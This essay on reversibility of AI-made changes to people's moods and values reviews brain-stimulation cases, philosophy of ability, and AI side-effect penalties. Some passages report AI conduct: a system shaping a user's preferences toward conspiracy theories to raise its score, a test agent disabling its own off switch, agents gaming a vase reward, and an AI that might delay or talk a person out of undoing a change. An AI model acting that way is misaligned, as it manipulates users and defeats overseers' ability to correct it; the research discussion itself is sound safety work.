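# The Capacity to Undo a Change and the Motive to Undo It

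## What it means for a change to remove the wish to undo it

A change to a person is reversible, in the everyday sense, if there is some way to undo it. Suppose an AI system that looks after Ruth's wellbeing raises her mood using a stimulator already implanted in her brain, and leaves an off switch on her bedside table. Ruth knows that if she presses the switch, her old mood will return within the hour, with no after-effects. She never presses it in the next thirty years, because she feels well and sees no reason to feel worse. Is the change reversible?

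The engineer who built the switch would say the change is reversible, and could show it by pressing the button. Ruth's sister might say it isn't, because the Ruth she grew up with has been gone for thirty years and a switch that nobody touches will not bring her back. They agree on the facts but disagree about what "reversible" has to cover. That matters to anyone drafting rules for an AI that can alter people's feelings or values, because reversibility is one of the first safeguards they will consider. Doctors already rely on it when they prefer a treatment they can stop, and engineers when they keep backups. Philosophers of freedom and wellbeing, economists who study choice, and researchers who study the side effects of AI have worked on parts of the problem, mostly under other names.

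### Path, motive and who holds them

Ruth is in her *baseline state* before the change and her *altered state* after it. The *undo path* is the set of steps that would bring her back to the baseline state, or close to it. For Ruth that is one press of a button; for another change it might be two years of therapy. A change has *technical reversibility*, as Ruth's does, if a working undo path exists, whether or not anyone wants to take it.

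The *motive to undo* is a desire or judgment that would lead someone to ask for the reversal. The definition includes judgment because a person can conclude that she ought to stop something without feeling any urge to stop. A change has *practical reversibility* if a working undo path exists and someone entitled to take it would want to. Usually that is the person who was changed, but it can also be a *trustee*, meaning another person or body with authority to order the reversal, such as a legal guardian or a medical panel. Ruth has no trustee. Her sister may want the old Ruth back very badly but has no authority to press the switch, so the change is technically but not practically reversible.

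In the economics of choice, a person's *menu* is the set of options open to her at a given moment. Every morning for thirty years, Ruth's menu includes going back to her old mood.

### Wireheading

A *wellbeing-promoting AI* is an AI whose goal is to make people's lives go better, and which can alter their moods, desires or values to do so. Parts of this are already a research aim, though neither of the following documents proposes putting anything in people's brains. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, tells the model to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing and not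 just to their immediate wants.

The extreme case is *wireheading*, which means producing reward or pleasure directly, for instance by stimulating the brain, instead of through the things that normally cause it. AI Safety Book's *What is a general purpose wellbeing function?* describes the usual worry that an AI pursuing happiness might wirehead humanity, which most people don't think counts as wellbeing. Writers on AI also use the word for a system that tampers with its own reward signal. The explainer *What is wireheading?* distinguishes that problem from the wireheading of people, which is the only kind that matters here.

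Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to chosen parts of the brain, has come close to removing a patient's wish to undo a change. In *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a Nautilus extract from her 2018 book, the science writer Lone Frank describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder whose electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, the man rated his wellbeing at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 4 volts, his wellbeing was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At 5 volts, it was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose back to 7. They settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked for more voltage so that he would be a little happier in the coming weeks, and Synofzik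 refused. Anyone could have turned the voltage back down in a minute, but the patient only wanted it raised.

Nautilus also describes a case from a 1986 medical journal that is closer to Ruth's. Doctors implanted an electrode in the thalamus of a woman with chronic pain and gave her a control to stimulate herself. She found the effect erotic and turned it up almost to full. Over two years she neglected her husband, her children and her own hygiene, sometimes pressing the button for whole days, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used. The control let her turn the stimulation off at any time, but it was her family who finally pressed her to seek help.

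That is a secondhand account of one patient, and most experience with electrodes is milder. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, an interview study with 18 patients, seven had abnormally high spirits for about two days after a change of settings. Most enjoyed those days and wished they had lasted longer, though two also found their energy a bit too much.

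Strong pleasure does not always remove the wish to end it. Kaj Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, points out that the brain has separate systems for enjoying a thing and for seeking it out. On his account, the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to the exclusion of all else were stimulating the seeking system, though people had assumed it was pleasure. So an engineer could wirehead someone and leave them wanting nothing else, not caring whether it continues, or even enjoying every minute and wanting it to stop. If Sotala is right, an AI that chooses how to raise Ruth's mood is also choosing, knowingly or not, whether she will ever want her old mood back.

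### Why an AI would have to keep its changes reversible

A *reversibility constraint* is a rule that lets the AI make only changes that someone can undo. The rule must specify what "can undo" means. The reason for having one is that the AI may be wrong about what is good for people.

It could easily be wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of the good life into four families. On hedonic theories, wellbeing depends on pleasure and the absence of suffering, and Ruth does very well by that measure. On desire theories, it depends on whether people get what they want, or what they would want if well informed, and she does well there too, at least by her present desires. But on objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship and accomplishment, are good for a person whether or not she cares about them, and on perfectionist theories, wellbeing depends on exercising human capacities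 like courage and practical wisdom. Ruth may be doing badly by either of these without noticing. Laukkonen and colleagues don't choose among the four, and they warn against AI that treats wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. An AI that chose the wrong theory would go on to alter people based on that mistake.

Askell and colleagues reason the same way about AI models. Training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it is not aware of, so people must stay able to notice and correct the errors. Humanity can get some things wrong as long as it avoids "irrecoverable mistakes". They are writing about human oversight of AI, but the argument also applies to altered moods. A designer who cannot guarantee that the AI's idea of a good life is correct can at least insist that somebody be able to repair the damage.

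We normally judge whether something was good for a person partly by whether she sticks with it, but this evidence is weaker when the change affects what she wants. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that once an AI can shape people's preferences, their later choices no longer independently show that they are better off. The greater the system's influence over their preferences, the greater the need for reversibility and for reflective endorsement, which is approval that survives careful thought. Ruth's thirty years of leaving the switch alone are therefore much weaker evidence that the change to her mood was good for her than they would be for an ordinary purchase.

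Both reasons depend on somebody actually correcting the mistakes. Call the *correction chance* the probability that, when a change turns out bad, someone does undo it. It has two factors:

correction chance = (chance that someone asks) × (chance that the undo then works)

Suppose an undo switch works 99 times in 100, and nine out of ten people with a bad change ask to use it. The chance that a bad change gets undone is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Now suppose the change also makes people content with it, so that only one in a hundred asks. The chance falls to 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, and a perfect switch would raise it only to 0.01.

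### Four combinations

A path may exist or not, and so may a motive. That makes four cases, each with an everyday example.

| | Someone entitled wants to go back | Nobody entitled wants to go back |
|---|---|---|
| **A way back exists** | A haircut one dislikes | A contentment that removes the wish to leave it |
| **No way back exists** | A regretted irreversible operation | A cured illness |

The haircut is the easy case, though undoing it mostly means waiting. *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery* (Pugh 2019) uses the common cold to separate two senses of "reversible". A cold is reversible in that it won't last forever, but not in what Pugh calls the full-blooded sense, because the sufferer cannot control whether and when it ends. A haircut is much the same. The distinction matters to Pugh because supporters of deep brain stimulation often prefer it to destroying brain tissue, arguing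 that doctors can switch it off. Both senses describe how a change can end, and a person might have full-blooded control over a change and never want to use it.

In a familiar kind of tragedy, a singer loses her top notes to throat surgery. She desperately wants them back, so she has the motive to undo the change, but she has no way to do it.

Appendicitis is an example of the cured illness. Once a surgeon removes the inflamed appendix, nobody can put it back, and nobody would ask. It would be odd to call the patient trapped. Ruth's contentment is the remaining case, and the table separates it from the cured illness because Ruth has a switch. But that difference depends on the example chosen. A patient who keeps an illness away with a daily tablet could stop tomorrow and be ill by the weekend, yet he never does. He belongs in the same cell of the table as Ruth. From outside they look alike,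 since each feels well and could go back but doesn't.

But he has no motive to undo the change because nothing is wrong. She may have none because she is better off too, or because the change altered the feelings by which she would have noticed that something was wrong. The central difficulty of the subject is telling which of these is true.

Asking the changed person whether she wants to stay changed does not settle whether the change was good for her. Sotala imagines an "anti-wirehead", somebody rewired to feel excruciating pain and to compulsively seek to stay in that state. If asked whether he wanted to go on, he would say yes, but hardly anyone would take this as proof that the rewiring was good for him. One reader replied to Sotala that we do sometimes learn what we want by trying it. If a person refuses sushi, then gives in and enjoys it from then on, we would ordinarily say he had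 been mistaken about sushi. Another reader answered that the person who avoids sushi wrongly expects to dislike it, whereas the person who refuses to wirehead correctly expects to enjoy it enormously and refuses anyway. This seems the better account of the two cases, and it suggests that wanting to stay counts for more when it corrects a false prediction than when the change itself produced the wanting.

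An AI can produce a case like Ruth's without trying to interfere with its off switch. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system's goal is to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, its best policy over any run longer than two steps is always to expose him. Bob ends up wanting the exposure he first hated. Carroll and colleagues add that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. They conclude that the formal structure alone may not be enough to show which outcome is right, and an observer watching Ruth and the man with the tablets has the same difficulty.

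### What the two labels leave out

This report uses "technical" and "practical" reversibility as working labels. Elsewhere, "practically reversible" often means that a change can be undone at reasonable cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) makes this idea precise for AI planning. In its example, a shopping agent can remove an item from the cart at a cost of 1. Once the order has shipped, getting back to a full cart requires a return (10), a new search (1) and another successful attempt to add the item (1), for a total of at least 12. The paper proposes asking whether an action is reversible within a budget. That question is useful, but it concerns the path back and not the wish to take it. If undoing a change would bankrupt Ruth, she has a bad path back, however much she wants to undo it.

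Research on AI agents generally considers only whether a change can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the actions of software agents by how far someone can undo them. It sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. None of these conditions concerns whether anyone would want the restoration. This is reasonable for files and databases, because deleting a file does not change its owner's opinion of it, and she will probably want it back if the deletion was a mistake. But an AI that alters moods and values may also remove the wish to undo what it did. Its designers have to test whether the change can be undone, and separately find out whether the person still wants to undo it and, if not, what happened to that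 wish.

It remains open whether the constraint should require only a way to undo a change or a motive to undo it as well. Ruth's change can be undone, but it would fail if a motive were required. So would the tablet that keeps an illness away, since nobody wants that illness back. It is also unclear whether a way to undo a change has any value if nobody will ever want to use it. Ruth's sister would call the switch an ornament, but Ruth might object if anyone proposed to take it off the bedside table.

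## Checking that a change can be undone

Someone has to find out whether Ruth's switch works before anyone can judge its value. Pressing it once and asking her how she feels would be a start. A proper check also covers which effects of the change go away, how completely and how quickly they do, what burden the reversal places on her, and who can start it.

### Which effects go back, and how far

Anyone checking whether a change can be undone has to check each of its effects separately. For example, doctors have argued for years about whether deep brain stimulation is reversible. Supporters point out that a doctor can switch the current off, but critics cite scarring that pathologists have found around the electrodes after patients died, and two patients who developed epilepsy after stimulation for chronic pain.

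Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, accepts the critics' evidence and defends the narrower claim that the procedure is reversible to a degree. Some of its effects last only while the current flows and others persist after it stops, so the degree depends on how many effects can be reversed and how much those effects matter. Minor surgery and amputation both have permanent effects, but a scar is less serious than the loss of a limb.

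Suppose Ruth became so content with her own company that she let most of her friendships lapse. The switch restores her old mood within the hour but not the friendships. A checker who wrote only "reversible" would miss that loss, so the mood and the friendships need separate entries.

Even for a single effect, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as restored. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that programmers use to record successive versions of their files. In ordinary cases, the command restored the files and the rest of the recorded state. When the programmer was halfway through merging two versions, it restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was under way, so a check of the files alone would have missed the loss.

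An undo can also remove later changes that should stay. In another of their tests, an agent (software that takes actions by itself) edited a file, and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. The researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this removed both the agent's mistake and the second writer's work. A more careful method, which compared the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the mistake. Where the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, this method made no change.

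Restoring Ruth's brain to exactly its state before the change would erase her memory of the thirty years since, and she would be right to refuse that. So an undo path only has to lead "close to" the baseline state. Whoever drafts the constraint has to say which parts should go back (her mood, say) and which should stay (her memories and whatever she has learned). Some parts will conflict, like the line that both writers changed. If Ruth married someone she would never have liked in her old mood, no procedure can restore the mood and guarantee that the marriage will be unaffected.

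### How long, at what cost, and in whose hands

A change that can be undone at first can become permanent over time. Pugh describes patients with movement disorders who had stimulation for more than four and a half years and kept some of its benefits after it stopped. The researchers who studied them suspected that years of stimulation had reorganised the brain. An earlier study, which stopped stimulation after only six months, found no such lasting effect. The reorganisation is a hypothesis, but someone who tests an off switch at six months can't rely on the result five years later. Pugh is not troubled by the finding, since what lasted was a benefit and the patients had years in which to stop before it became permanent. That is reassuring for someone who might want to stop, but Ruth would let those years pass without stopping.

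How long it takes to undo a change also matters, because the person has to want to undo it the whole time. Ruth has to want her old mood back only for the second it takes to press a button. If the only way back were two years of therapy, she would have to keep wanting it for two years, perhaps while the therapy made her feel steadily worse.

A change is not reversible in Pugh's full-blooded sense if nobody can control when it ends. For example, some effects of inserting electrodes wear off soon after the operation, but doctors cannot make them wear off sooner. A reversibility constraint has to use the full-blooded sense. Otherwise an AI could comply by raising Ruth's mood with a drug that wears off after twenty-five years, and nobody could correct a mistake during that time.

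Pugh values control mainly because some treatments are what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls transformative experiences. They are radically new to the person and change her fundamentally, so she cannot know beforehand what she is agreeing to. With a stimulator, she can find out what the changed life is like and then choose whether to keep it, whereas an operation that destroys brain tissue commits her before she knows.

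Undoing a change may also require giving up more than money or effort. Pugh retells the case of a man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulation made him so manic that he was no longer competent to make decisions. With the stimulation off, his mind cleared, but he was so disabled that he would have to live in a nursing home. With it on, he could move acceptably but would have to live in a psychiatric ward. He chose to have it on, and made that decision while it was off. Although the stimulation could be reliably switched on and off, a checker would still have to record that turning it off left him severely disabled, and that he could not have weighed the choice himself while manic.

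Control gets harder when a change reaches many people. *Reversible Experiments* (Bergen, 2015) calls a technology reversible only if a society can stop developing and using it and can undo its undesirable consequences. Bergen applies these conditions to the burial of highly radioactive waste deep underground. Plans for such sites allow operators to change course or retrieve the waste for a period, possibly up to a century after the first waste goes in. Retrieval gets harder as they seal the tunnels, and is no longer realistic once the site is closed. Bergen, following an earlier critic, points out that retrieval therefore gets harder as reasons for it become more likely to appear, such as better treatments for the waste or signs that the site is failing.

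He also asks whether an authorised body would be "reasonably able to switch" to another solution, which is a harder condition to meet than being able to switch in principle. Regulations, test sites and institutional commitments each make a change of course a little harder, and together they can lock a society in. The same could happen if a wellbeing-promoting AI raised the mood of a whole town. Employers and clinics would adapt to contented people, and in time a resident who pressed her switch might find no job that suited her old self and no doctor who remembered how to treat her. Both of Bergen's conditions apply here too, because an AI could stop altering people without restoring their old moods.

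### How AI research has measured reversibility

AI researchers came to reversibility through the problem of side effects. A robot that earns reward for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path unless the designer thought to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general remedy: subtract from the robot's reward a penalty for the disruption it causes. The penalty depends on how far the present state of the world has moved from a comparison state. (The paper calls this the baseline, though it need not be the way things were at the start.)

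To measure the movement, they define the reachability of one state from another. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1.

R(x; y) = the highest average value of γ^N that the agent can achieve

If γ is 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state ten steps away has about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the probability that the agent ever reaches the state.

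The obvious penalty is 1 − R(present; comparison), which is large when the agent cannot get back. But it is already at its maximum after one broken vase, so the agent may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability fixes this by counting all the states that the agent has cut off:

penalty = (1/|S|) × the sum, over every state s, of max(R(comparison; s) − R(present; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states. For each state, the agent compares how reachable that state would have been with how reachable it is now. It ignores any gains and averages the losses over all states.

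In a simple example, a robot stands on square 1 of a row of four squares, and a box stands on square 2. The robot can walk and can push the box to the right, but it cannot pull the box or get past it. The robot and box therefore have six possible arrangements, all reachable from the start. Let γ be 1, and let the comparison state be the one in which the robot did nothing.

| What the robot does | Arrangements it can still reach | Obvious penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
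|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes the box one square | 5 of 6 | 1 | 1/6, or about 0.17 |
| Pushes the box two squares | 3 of 6 | 1 | 3/6, or 0.5 |

Krakovna and colleagues ran a larger version in which the shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it got stuck permanently. Agents with the obvious penalty took that route, while agents with the relative penalty took a longer one that left the box where they could still move it.

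The choice of comparison state also caused problems. When it was the starting state, agents with the relative penalty interfered with changes they hadn't caused. One took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. When it was the world as it would have been without the agent, some agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected their reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. The paper instead compares each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. Similar problems could arise with people. An AI that compared Ruth with her condition on the day it arrived would have a reason to stop her from changing on her own, for instance by falling in love. If it compared her with how she would have been without it, it might cure her appendicitis and then have a reason to make her ill again.

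Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related measure, attainable utility, which uses goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of reward functions, which can be arbitrary, and calculates the most the agent could earn under each one from the present state and from the comparison state. The penalty is the average size of the difference, whether it is a gain or a loss. Suppose three reward functions each give one point for finishing with the box on square 2, 3 or 4 respectively. At the start, all three points are attainable. One push puts the first out of reach, for a penalty of 1/3, and two pushes put two out of reach, for a penalty of 2/3.

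In one test, the agent could disable its own off switch. When the comparison was with the world without the agent, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those also penalised for gains left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder desirable change.

They acknowledge that the exact measure requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is feasible only in toy worlds, and that it treats all states as equally worth keeping, although people value some far more than others. In *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues tried to learn reversibility from experience instead. They trained a neural network to give each state a score that tends to rise as time passes, so a step that raises the score is probably hard to reverse. But the scores depend on whose behaviour the network learns from. A network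 that watched only a master of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, would learn that broken vases come before whole ones. Rahaman and colleagues settled on an agent that moves at random, which will rarely mend anything, so the scores may mark a breakage as hard to reverse even when a skilled person could repair it.

Current research on software agents cites these penalties as forerunners but mostly uses something simpler, a label for each action. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes:

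- actions with no effect;
- actions the agent can fully reverse by itself;
- actions it can compensate for at a known cost;
- actions that need a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to put right;
- irreversible actions.

By default, their software pauses for approval on anything in the last three classes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses similar classes and computes a reversibility ratio for a whole task. It also separates the agent's context and beliefs, which an operator can always roll back by deleting recent text, from the state of the world, which is only partly recoverable. A person's beliefs can't be rolled back this way.

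Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, work backwards from a proposed action to a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, based on a human expert's notes about the software, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step. A sequence with steps scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0 therefore scores 0, and the system blocks any action whose sequence scores under 0.80. In simulated customer service, the method raised average performance in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and task area. Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis and "not proof that recovery will succeed". According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, rollback is the rarest of the capabilities it covers, and the benchmarks where testing it matters most score only whether an action was correct.

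### Whose options the measures count

Relative reachability and attainable utility both concern what the agent could bring about. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the futures attainable utility protects are the agent's own options.

Ruth's case can be modeled as a world with two states, old mood and raised mood, one hour-long step apart, with γ at 0.99. The comparison state is the old mood. After the change, the old mood's reachability falls from 1 to 0.99, while the raised mood becomes easier to reach, which the formula ignores. The penalty is (0.01 + 0) / 2, or only 0.005. Without a switch it would be 0.5. The penalty would be the same whether Ruth pressed the switch every morning or the AI had arranged things so that she never would. Ruth need not even be able to reach the switch, so long as the AI can.

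Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that these measures take the agent's perspective, and propose one that measures what a human could achieve. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the chance that she would attain it if she had it, discounted for delay. Her power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squares of these chances. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also by Heitzig and Potham, described an earlier version as a compromise between reachability and attainable utility.

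Ignoring the short delay, Ruth with her switch could attain either of two moods for certain, so her power is log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. If the switch worked only half the time and she had one try, her power would be log₂(1 + 0.25), or about 0.32 bits. With no switch it would be 0. Heitzig and Potham leave her actual goals out of the measure, arguing that people's goals change and that nobody can identify them reliably. This is a real improvement, because an AI cannot raise Ruth's score simply by making her want what she already has. But it also means that a switch she will never want to use adds as much to her power as one she uses daily, so the measure is a good test of technical reversibility but does not test practical reversibility.

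It also depends on what Ruth would manage if going back were her goal. An engineer who says the switch would work if someone tried it is making the same kind of conditional claim, and philosophers have been arguing about such claims for more than a century.

### "It would work if she tried"

According to the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back to G. E. Moore in 1912, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it, or would be likely enough to, if she chose to. Some versions replace choosing with trying or intending. On this analysis, Ruth is able to press the switch, since she would press it if she chose to.

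Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, discuss two famous counterexamples. Keith Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so he is quite unable to touch them. In Susan Wolf's example, the victim of an attack on a dark street would scream if she chose to, but she is too paralysed by fear even to consider it. Both people pass the test and yet seem unable to act. An AI could put Ruth in Lehrer's position if the change to her mood also left her with such a horror of the switch that she could not bring her hand near it. The switch would still work if she tried it.

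Kadri Vihvelin replies that the victim *is* able to scream, because she knows how to and doesn't have laryngitis. The victim can't bring herself to scream, and people confuse this with being unable to scream. If Vihvelin is right, even the horrified Ruth is able to go back.

Southwood and Gilabert answer with a dilemma about what "bringing oneself" to do a thing involves. If it means choosing after deliberation, Vihvelin can say that the victim is able to scream because, though too frightened to deliberate, she might still scream on impulse. But the analysis then makes ability depend on what one would do after deliberating, which gives wrong answers in other cases. If a friend throws a cricket ball at you as you walk through her door, you may be perfectly able to catch it, though you would certainly miss if you stopped to think. If "bringing oneself" instead involves only the plain sort of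 choice that every intentional act requires, then someone incapable of that choice has no route to the act, and it is hard to see how she could be able to perform it. Vihvelin could insist that she is able to anyway. But the only obvious reason for thinking that the victim can't *bring herself* to scream is that she has no route to screaming, and Vihvelin would already have rejected that kind of reason.

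The dilemma looks sound, and it suggests a sensible way to treat Ruth's case. If the change has only stopped her from reasoning her way to pressing the switch, and she might still press it on a bad afternoon, she can still undo the change. She can't undo it if the change has left her incapable of choosing to press the switch, even if the switch works.

Most missing motives are much milder than that. David Estlund, writing about justice, argues in *Reply to Wiens* (Estlund 2015) that people can't escape a duty by pleading that they can't bring themselves to do it, because an ordinary lack of will is not an inability. One of his examples is a lazy man who can't bring himself to take his rubbish all the way to the kerb. On Estlund's test, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. He grants that fear can cause a real inability. On a tall ladder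 there are rungs that a climber doesn't want to climb and won't, though she could. Higher up, she may be so terrified that she can no longer think straight, and then she is unable to climb.

Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, thinks this counts too many people as able. Danny starts a book, finds it hard, and drops it within a week. Claudia works on one for a year, loses confidence, and gives up, then does the same several more times. On Wiens's view, Danny may well be able to write a book, but Claudia is not, because her repeated good-faith attempts end in failure. Estlund replies with Tal, a lawyer who gives up his practice to write and, after months of hard work, reluctantly decides that he would rather be a lawyer. Tal also gave up in good faith, but it would be odd to say that he was unable to write a book.

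The dispute doesn't matter when a change can be undone by pressing a button, since anyone who tries in good faith will succeed. It matters when undoing the change takes longer, as with the two years of therapy. Someone who starts that therapy four times and gives up each time in despair is able to undo the change by Estlund's test but not by Wiens's. Tal shows that Wiens's test is probably not a correct account of ability, but it is still the safer one for a reversibility constraint. Estlund has to guard against people who use their own unwillingness as an excuse, and nobody is accusing the patient of shirking. The drafter needs to know whether a mistake would be corrected, and four honest failures are strong evidence that it would not.

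Neither test helps with Ruth, who has never tried. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, offers one that does. She would refuse to dance like a chicken in front of her students, though she obviously can. She proposes that a person is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get them to try, even one that nobody could really offer, such as immortality, and unable if no incentive would. Someone close to death from exhaustion, for example, could not stay awake for any prize. Stemplowska makes an exception for people who refuse because they think the act is wrong. A pacifist may be able to kill even if no incentive would get them to do it.

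By this test, lacking the motive to undo a change counts as lacking the capacity only if nothing would get the person to try. The contented Ruth would press the switch tonight if her sister's life depended on it, so she can go back but doesn't want to, and the change is still technically reversible. If the horrified Ruth would not press it even to save her sister's life, she has lost the capacity, and the change fails the technical check unless someone else can work the switch.

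Stemplowska's exception for moral convictions needs an amendment before anyone applies it to an AI. She reasons that such convictions express who people are and do not constrain them, which is plausible for convictions a person came to by herself. But if the AI's change left Ruth convinced that returning to her old mood would be a sin, and no incentive could change her mind, the exception would still class her as able to go back. A conviction that came with the change should count as part of it, and so as a possible obstacle to undoing it.

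### Ways back that exist only on paper

A checker could offer Ruth a modest sum to spend one week with the stimulator off. If she accepts, the checker learns that the switch works on her and that she is still capable of using it. Ways to undo a change that exist only on paper are most commonly ones nobody has tried, and a trial on somebody else is a poor substitute for a trial on the person concerned. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then used the browser's command for reopening it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a more elaborate editor. They conclude that "there is an undo command" is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

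A checker should also look at where the evidence comes from. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of its classification rules, but the two had derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the result shows only that the program follows them. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, he agreed with the original label on 75. Similarly, if the only evidence that Ruth's mood will return is a line in the specification that the AI itself drafted, she has little assurance that it will.

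Records can be missing or out of date. To restore Ruth's old mood, someone must have measured it before the change. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule for software, an action gets the easier rating that a saved copy would earn only if someone has confirmed the copy beforehand. The same rule would suit people. It would also make sense to give each result an expiry date, because stimulation behaved so differently after six months and after four and a half years, and to repeat the check whenever a clinic closes or a manufacturer stops making parts.

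The most serious defect is a method of undoing the change that depends on the AI. For example, the AI might keep the only record of Ruth's old settings, or the button on her bedside table might only send it a request. Relative reachability would not penalize this arrangement, because the AI *could* restore her, but it might not choose to. The constraint exists in case the AI is wrong about what is good for her, and an AI that wrongly thinks she is better off in her altered state has a reason to delay the request or talk her out of it. The trial week should therefore take place with the AI shut down, and Ruth or her doctor should work the switch using records that the AI cannot edit.

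## Finding out whether anyone would want to undo it

If Ruth spends a week with her stimulator off to prove that the switch works, someone can ask her afterward whether she wants the current back. They would learn more from her answer than from the thirty years she left the switch alone, because people leave switches alone for at least five reasons, and only one of them is that the change was good.

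### Five reasons to leave a switch alone

Perhaps Ruth doesn't want her old mood back because the new one really is better. She would then be like the man who takes a daily tablet to prevent an illness.

But the change may also have altered the standards she judges by. Suppose Ruth used to think a day well spent if she had finished something difficult, and now thinks so if the day was pleasant. She can remember her old life accurately and still find it a poor one, because she is judging it by a standard the AI gave her.

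Or she may no longer know what going back would be like. After thirty years, she might remember that she used to cry at films but be unable to imagine how it felt.

Inertia is a more ordinary reason. Ruth might choose her old mood if she had to choose, but nothing ever makes her. Some people also keep a change because everyone around them has it. If the AI has raised the whole town's mood and Ruth alone went back, she would be the only melancholy person at every dinner. She might hate that, but be glad to go back if her friends did too.

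(Someone who longs for her old mood but is too terrified to touch the switch has a motive and lacks the capacity, so a checker should catch her when testing the undo path.)

To tell these reasons apart, a checker can ask Ruth several times whether she wants to go back, changing one thing each time.

| What the checker does | What it suggests if she now wants to go back |
|---|---|
| Shows her diaries, recordings and old friends' accounts of her | She had forgotten what the old mood was like |
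| Makes her pick a mood, with neither one as the default | Inertia was keeping her where she was |
| Asks whether she would go back if everyone else did | She didn't want to go back alone |
| Turns the stimulator off and asks her then | Her standards changed with her mood, or she had forgotten more than a diary could restore |

The last row leaves two possibilities open. The checker can tell them apart by turning the stimulator back on and asking Ruth again a day later, while she still remembers the week clearly. If she still wants her old mood, she had forgotten it and now remembers. If the wish disappears soon after the current returns, even though she remembers the week, then the wish depends on which state she is in.

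If Ruth wants to keep the change every time, the change is good by both her old and new standards. It could still be bad for her on an objective-list theory, and questioning her would not settle that. But the checker can now compare her with the man with the tablets, who looked just like her from the outside. If the checker takes away his tablets and waits until he is ill, he will ask for them back.

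### Which of her wishes to ask about

A person can want to go back and want to stay at the same time, so the checker has to decide which wish counts. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a case that shows the difference between the two. Someone offers to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

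You would probably refuse the injection, and if he gave it to you anyway, you would always regret being an addict. But your regret might be mild, since the only practical burden is remembering to carry the drug, while your desire for it each morning is extremely strong. Some theories of wellbeing, which Parfit calls summative, add up all of a person's desires, counting each fulfilled desire as a plus and each frustrated one as a minus, weighted by its strength. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 10, and your wish to be cured has a total strength of 500. By the fifty-first morning, the fulfilled desires outweigh the frustrated one, so a summative theory implies that the injection benefited you.

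Parfit finds this implausible, as most people will. One repair would be to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have, but Parfit rejects it because it implies that agony can't be bad for someone. A person in agony intensely wants not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire, so the repaired theory would have to ignore it.

His own solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The desire for this morning's injection is a *local* preference. Your global preference, which takes all those mornings into account, is to be cured rather than live as an addict.

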